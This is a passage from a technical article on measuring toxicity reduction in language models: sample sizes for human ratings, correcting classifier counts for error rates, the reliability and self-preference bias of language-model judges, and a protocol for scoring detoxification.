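Having raters choose between paired texts also requires about as many texts as having them label each text separately. Suppose 10 percent of the original model's texts and 5 percent of the detoxified model's are toxic, and each pair combines one random text from each model. The original model's text is the only toxic one in 9.5 percent of pairs, the detoxified model's is the only toxic one in 4.5 percent, and the other 86 percent are ties. The 5-point margin equals the difference between the two models' toxicity rates. Detecting it reliably takes about 440 pairs, and labelling requires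 almost exactly the same number of texts per model.

Pairwise comparisons need fewer texts only if raters also distinguish degrees of rudeness, and then the margin between two models no longer measures the difference between their rates of toxic text. For example, Quark's margin over GPT-2 was much larger than the estimated fall in flagged continuations. Pairwise comparisons are therefore better for ranking similar methods than for checking the size of an apparent gain.

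### How many texts people must read

If the true toxicity rates are p₁ before detoxification and p₂ after it, the number of texts needed from each model is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 sets a 5 percent chance of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 sets an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one.

| Toxic before | Toxic after | Texts per model |
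|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | about 200 |
| 10% | 5% | about 430 |
| 4% | 2% | about 1,140 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,670 |

Each row halves the toxicity rate, but a halving is harder to detect when toxicity is rarer. DeepMind's 2021 study used 300 texts per model, which is enough to detect a fall from 10 to 4 percent if the texts are a simple random sample. With 100 texts per model, the rate would have to fall from 10 to about 1 percent to be detected as reliably.

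Measuring the size of a gain takes more texts than detecting it. With 430 texts per model, an observed fall from 10 to 5 percent has a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 8.5 points. Reducing that margin to 1 point takes about 5,300 texts per model.

Using the same prompts for both models can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed. In the best case, every prompt that leads the detoxified model to produce toxic text does the same to the original, and about 155 prompts are enough to distinguish a toxicity rate of 10 percent from one of 5 percent.

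### Why raters need the low-scoring texts

Raters who saw only flagged texts would never see the 20 toxic texts left in the 1,000-text example. They would correct only the false positives, which would tend to make the detoxified model look even better than the classifier does.

False negatives are scattered among harmless texts, so raters must read many texts to find them. If raters find nothing toxic in n randomly chosen low-scoring texts, the true rate among such texts could still be as high as about 3/n. They would therefore have to find nothing toxic in about 300 texts to rule out a rate above 1 percent, and in about 3,000 to rule out a rate above 0.1 percent. A developer can still oversample high-scoring texts and reweight the results, as DeepMind's researchers did.

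### A published check on 60 prompts

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, look for the attention heads (small components that pass information between tokens) most responsible for toxic output, and shift those heads' activity while the model writes. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, the average Detoxify score over three collections of prompts fell 26 percent, from 0.341 to 0.254.

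Two people rated outputs for 20 prompts from each collection, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each output. The share of toxic ratings was 0.240 for the original model, 0.203 with an earlier steering method, and 0.184 with the new one, which is 23 percent lower than for the original model. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the gains in the automatic scores were real.

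The match between 26 and 23 percent is weak evidence because the test used only 60 outputs per method. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 24 percent from 18.4 percent would take about 830. With 60, the 5.6-point fall has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the result is compatible with anything from a 9-point rise in toxicity to a 20-point fall. Even with the best possible pairing by prompt, the test would have needed about 140 prompts.

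The number of rated outputs is unclear. The protocol describes 60 outputs for each of three methods, but the raters' instructions give 60 as the total, which would leave 20 per method. Two yes-or-no ratings of each of 60 outputs must also average to a multiple of 1/120, and none of the three published averages is one. For example, 0.240 lies between 28/120 and 29/120. Some ratings may therefore be missing or weighted.

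Both raters were authors of the paper. They agreed on 87 percent of toxicity labels. About 21 percent of labels were toxic, and two people labeling at random at that rate would agree 67 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.6.

### Disagreement, culture and strain

When raters disagree, the rule for combining their answers can change the result. Suppose detoxification makes a group of texts slightly milder, so that 40 percent of people call each one toxic instead of 60 percent. Measured toxicity falls from 100 percent to zero if each text is labeled by majority vote, but only by a third if the ratings are averaged. A developer should choose the rule before seeing the labels and use the same rule to calculate the classifier's error rates.

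Some disagreement remains even with many raters. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had 15 people rate each of 521 sentences for toxicity on a scale from 1 to 7. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 for toxicity, compared with 0.86 when people rated how positive or negative sentences were. The 0.68 is higher than the 0.48 in DeepMind's study, but Vaugrante and Hagendorff deliberately used sentences that ranged from mild to very toxic, which makes agreement easier.

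Adding raters from one place does not show how people elsewhere would react. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of question answering, drew its raters from North America and lists their cultural and linguistic perspective as a possible source of bias. Wang and colleagues caution that their English results may not carry over to other languages, because standards of toxicity depend on culture. Human ratings measure a gain for a particular group of readers, so a report should describe that group. For text in a dialect or about a minority, the raters should include people who know the dialect or belong to the minority.

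Larger samples also expose raters to more abuse. If 10 percent of one model's texts and 5 percent of the other's are toxic, labelling 430 from each means reading about 65 toxic texts. With three raters per text, that makes nearly 200 readings, and oversampling high scores adds more. The raters for *CausalDetox* could take breaks and raise concerns with the organizers. *Judge's Verdict* describes task quotas and regular breaks even for material without sensitive content. Quotas lengthen a study of toxicity, and developers should allow for that time rather than shrink the sample.

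### Correcting a classifier's count

A developer who knows a classifier's error rates can recover the true toxicity rate from its count. Let p be the true rate, s the classifier's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. The classifier flags a share s of the toxic texts and a share f of the harmless ones, so the rate it reports is

R = s p + f (1 − p) = f + (s − f) p

Subtracting f and dividing by s − f gives

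p = (R − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models that grade other models.

In the 1,000-text example, the second classifier with independent errors has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 10 percent, and it flags 11.7 percent of the filtered texts. The formula gives (11.7 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 2.4 percent, which is the true rate.

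The training classifier had the same error rates before filtering but now flags nothing, so the formula gives (0 − 10) / 70, or −14 percent. The answer is impossible because the old error rates no longer apply. On the filtered texts, the classifier's sensitivity and false-positive rate are both zero, so the formula becomes 0/0. New labels therefore cannot correct the training classifier's count here, because a classifier that classifies every text the same way provides no information about which are toxic.

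Outdated error rates can also produce a plausible but wrong estimate. Suppose training lowers a classifier's sensitivity from 80 to 50 percent while its false-positive rate stays at 10 percent, and 6 percent of the new model's texts are toxic. The classifier flags 12.4 percent of the texts. Correcting this with the old rates gives 3.4 percent, little more than half the true figure. People must therefore label the detoxified model's own texts to measure the current error rates.

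*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that borrowed error rates can badly distort a comparison. Two language models answered biology questions with known answers, and a third model, the judge, marked each answer right or wrong. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95 percent interval that excluded zero by a wide margin.

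The judge was much better at marking the second model's answers than the first's. Its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate was 0.38 for the second model and 0.09 for the first. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the confident mistake but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, because the formula divides by a number close to zero. Comparing a model before and after detoxification carries the same risk.

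When toxicity is rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate. In the example, assuming a rate of 9 instead of 10 percent raises the corrected figure from 2.4 to 3.8 percent, and assuming 11 percent lowers it to 1.0 percent. A confidence interval has to include this uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does so by repeating the calculation 10,000 times, each time resampling the papers under study and drawing new error rates from the range consistent with its 164 labelled pairs. This still assumes that the error rates are the same for all 65,704 pairs it corrects.

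### Tests and estimates from 2026

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a pass-or-fail test. The developer sets a limit t on the true failure rate, such as 5 percent toxic texts. People label a small sample to measure the judge's error rates, and the judge, which can be a classifier or a language model, labels N further texts. The limit corresponds to a reported rate of t′ = f + (s − f)t. To keep the chance of passing a model that is at the limit near 5 percent, the reported rate must fall below

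t′ − 1.645 √[t′(1 − t′)/N + t² s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − t)² f(1 − f)/n₀]

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of toxic and harmless texts in the human-labelled sample. With few labels, the last two terms grow and the test becomes stricter.

Suppose people label 500 of the filtered texts in the example, 12 of them toxic, and the second classifier scores 10,000 more. A model at the 5 percent limit would have a reported rate of 13.5 percent, and the allowance for uncertainty lowers the pass mark to 11.1 percent. This model's reported rate is 11.7 percent, so it fails, although its true rate is 2.4 percent. It would have passed a test based only on the 500 human labels, because 2.4 percent is below that test's pass mark of 3.4 percent.

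The classifier makes the evidence worse here because it raises too many false alarms. Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which adding a judge beats direct counting. For a limit close to the true rate, it is

(s − f)² > [p s(1 − s) + (1 − p) f(1 − f)] / [p(1 − p)]

In the example, the left side is 0.49 and the right side is 3.9, so the corrected count would need about eight times as many human labels as a direct count to reach the same precision. At 80 percent sensitivity, the classifier would be worth adding only if it wrongly flagged no more than about 1 percent of harmless texts.

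The test assumes that both samples are independent draws from the same model's output, that the judge flags toxic texts more often than harmless ones, and that human labels are correct. Feng and colleagues leave open how to handle disagreement among raters. They describe the error control as guaranteed for finite samples, but their theorem includes an additional error that shrinks only as the numbers of labelled toxic and harmless texts grow. Twelve toxic texts give limited protection, and Feng and colleagues warn that the approximation may lose accuracy when failures are rare. They also require separate labels for choosing the judge.

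Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, aim for a more precise estimate instead of a test. They estimate the failure rate together with the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate, choosing the values that best explain both the human labels and the judge's labels. They restrict the judge's two rates to ranges that the human labels make plausible. On a collection of safe and unsafe chatbot answers, this reduced the mean squared error by about 9 percent. A version that estimates the judge's rates separately for texts on which it is more or less confident reduced the error by about 30 percent when labels were scarce.

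The method reduces random error but introduces some bias, and it has no guarantee like the test's. If the assumed error rates are fixed at wrong values, no amount of data removes the bias. At a true rate of 2.4 percent, a one-point error in the false-positive rate causes about 40 times as much bias as a one-point error in the sensitivity. The theory covers fixed values, but in practice Shen and colleagues take the ranges from the same labels they use for the estimate.

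Their analysis also shows how much a classifier can reduce the number of human labels needed. A widely used alternative, PPI++, starts from the share of toxic texts in the human-labelled sample. It then adds a fraction of the difference between the classifier's toxicity rate on all texts and its rate on the labelled ones. The fraction is set to minimize random error, so a poor classifier has little influence. With unlimited classifier scores, the proportional reduction in the estimate's variance equals the squared correlation between the classifier's verdicts and the human labels. For the second classifier in the example, the reduction is only 11 percent. For a classifier with 90 percent sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent, it would be 73 percent.

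### Whether language-model judges can replace raters

A language-model judge can consider context and follow written instructions, so it might make fewer errors than older classifiers. In the study by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, ten language models rated the same 521 sentences as the human raters, using three levels of instruction and four rating scales. Their average toxicity ratings differed from the human average by 0.16 points on the seven-point scale. Perspective API's average was 0.82 points below the human average, and Detoxify's was 1.03 points below. Part of that gap may come from converting the classifiers' probabilities, which do not measure severity, into severity ratings.

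The judges were less accurate on single sentences. In 83 percent of the designs, the typical error was more than half a point. A scale from −3 to 3 made judges overrate toxicity by 0.31 points on average. The choice of model mattered more than any other design decision. Studies that use different judges or instructions may therefore report different toxicity for the same texts. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also cite a finding that fewer than 8 percent of papers using such a judge explicitly check it against human ratings.

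A judge's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the text. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to label hate speech and checked 100 texts from each of nine models by hand. The judge disagreed with the human labels on 36 percent of texts from OPT, an older Meta model, and on none from two recent OpenAI models. Those two models refused more than 80 percent of the study's requests and wrote no hate speech, so their texts were easy to label.

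Most of the judge's errors on OPT's texts were false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags more texts from an unpolished original model than from a cautious detoxified one would overstate the gain, even if it was not used to train either model. On an earlier set of human-labelled texts, the judge's F1 score ranged from 0.75 for texts about Asian people to 0.96 for texts about Christians.

The largest comparison of automatic scores with human judgments on detoxified text is *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025). It used 16,600 pairs, each made up of a toxic sentence and a rewrite by one of 20 systems, across nine languages. Native speakers saw the two sentences in random order and chose the more toxic one, or neither. The study then measured how closely the automatic scores' ranking of the rewrites matched the human choices.

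The usual classifier score is the probability that the rewrite is non-toxic. Protasov and colleagues proposed a score that also depends on the original sentence and a version rewritten by a person. It is 0 if the rewrite looks more toxic than the original and 1 if it looks at least as harmless as the human version. The new score correlated better with human choices in every language except English, where the usual score correlated slightly better.

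General language models did even better than the new classifier score in most languages. The new score beat all of them only in Chinese, and GPT-4.1-mini did well in every language. A small Llama model, trained on human ratings of 14 systems and tested on the other six, did best in Amharic, Chinese, English, German and Ukrainian. On a separate Russian collection, however, the new classifier score beat both language-model judges, the reverse of the Russian result in the main benchmark.

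These correlations, which the study plots without listing their values, support using language-model judges to rank detoxified texts, but they do not show that a judge's estimate of the toxicity rate is accurate. A rewrite can also be less toxic than the original and still be harmful. A language-model judge can replace an older held-out classifier, but people still have to measure its error rates on each model's output.

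### When the judge is related to the trained model

A language-model judge loses much of its independence if it, or a closely related model, supplied the training data for the model it judges. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same small model, called "students", on 30,000 answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3. The three large models then judged contests between the students. The leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If a judge gives its own student 60 percent of wins and the other judge gives that student 40, the average is 50 and the score is 20 percent.

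| Relation between data source and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data source trained on the judge's answers | 19.3 to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These figures are for GPT-4o and Gemini with students based on Mistral-7B. For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero even when each judged its own student, so the bias is common but not universal. The score was also higher when students copied a model's answers (23.6 percent) than when they learned from its choices between pairs of answers (5.2 percent).

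The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a trained BERT classifier identified the student correctly 82 percent of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the GPT-4o and Gemini score from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. The students had apparently learned stylistic habits that the judges favoured. Telling a judge to be fair would therefore be a weak remedy. In a test on human-labelled pairs, changing the prompt did not reduce the bias, but adjusting the scores with a held-out set reduced it from 17.8 to 7.3.

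Later work suggests that hiding model names does not help much either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by only about 8 percent. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines judges' preferences for their whole model family and stresses that bias must be separated from real differences in quality. Agreement between related language models is not independent confirmation, according to *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026), just as it is not for classifiers trained on the same labels.

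None of these studies measured toxicity. But Li and colleagues found more leakage on subjective questions, and toxicity is subjective, so a similar bias is plausible when a model related to the judge has selected or written the training text. Reinforcement learning could increase this bias, but their study did not test that.

### A scoring protocol

Even an error-free measure exaggerates progress if a developer uses it to pick the best result. Suppose 20 saved versions of a model (checkpoints) all have a true toxicity rate of 5 percent, and a perfect classifier scores 500 texts from each. The lowest of the 20 measured rates will be about 3.2 percent on average, by chance. Developers therefore need to choose a checkpoint using different texts, as well as a different classifier, from those they use to measure its final toxicity rate.

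1. The training classifier filters, steers or rewards the model. The developer publishes its scores only as a record of training, under the name "apparent gain".

2. A second classifier, trained on different labels, selects the checkpoint and settings such as steering strength. The developer combines its score with a measure of fluency. In one *CausalDetox* experiment, the setting with the best Detoxify score, 0.011, had a fluency rating of only 0.45 out of 2.

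3. A third classifier or language-model judge reports the result, on new prompts and after all choices are final. It should have public weights, so that others can repeat the measurement, and no close relation to any model that wrote, labelled or selected the training data. It scores the original and the detoxified model with the same version, threshold and instructions.

4. People who did not develop the method label random texts from both models, including texts that every classifier scores as harmless. At least three people see each text with its prompt, without knowing which model wrote it. They mark open and implicit abuse separately, and also whether the text makes sense and answers the prompt. The developer sets the sample size in advance from the smallest gain that would matter.

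5. The developer measures the reporting classifier's sensitivity and false-positive rate separately for each model and publishes both with confidence intervals. The main result is the human-rated gain with its own interval, next to the apparent gain measured on the same prompts and in the same units.

A developer who can afford only a few hundred labels should use them on a simple random sample of each model's outputs and report the direct count. A classifier improves on that count only if it raises very few false alarms, and checking that would use up the same labels.
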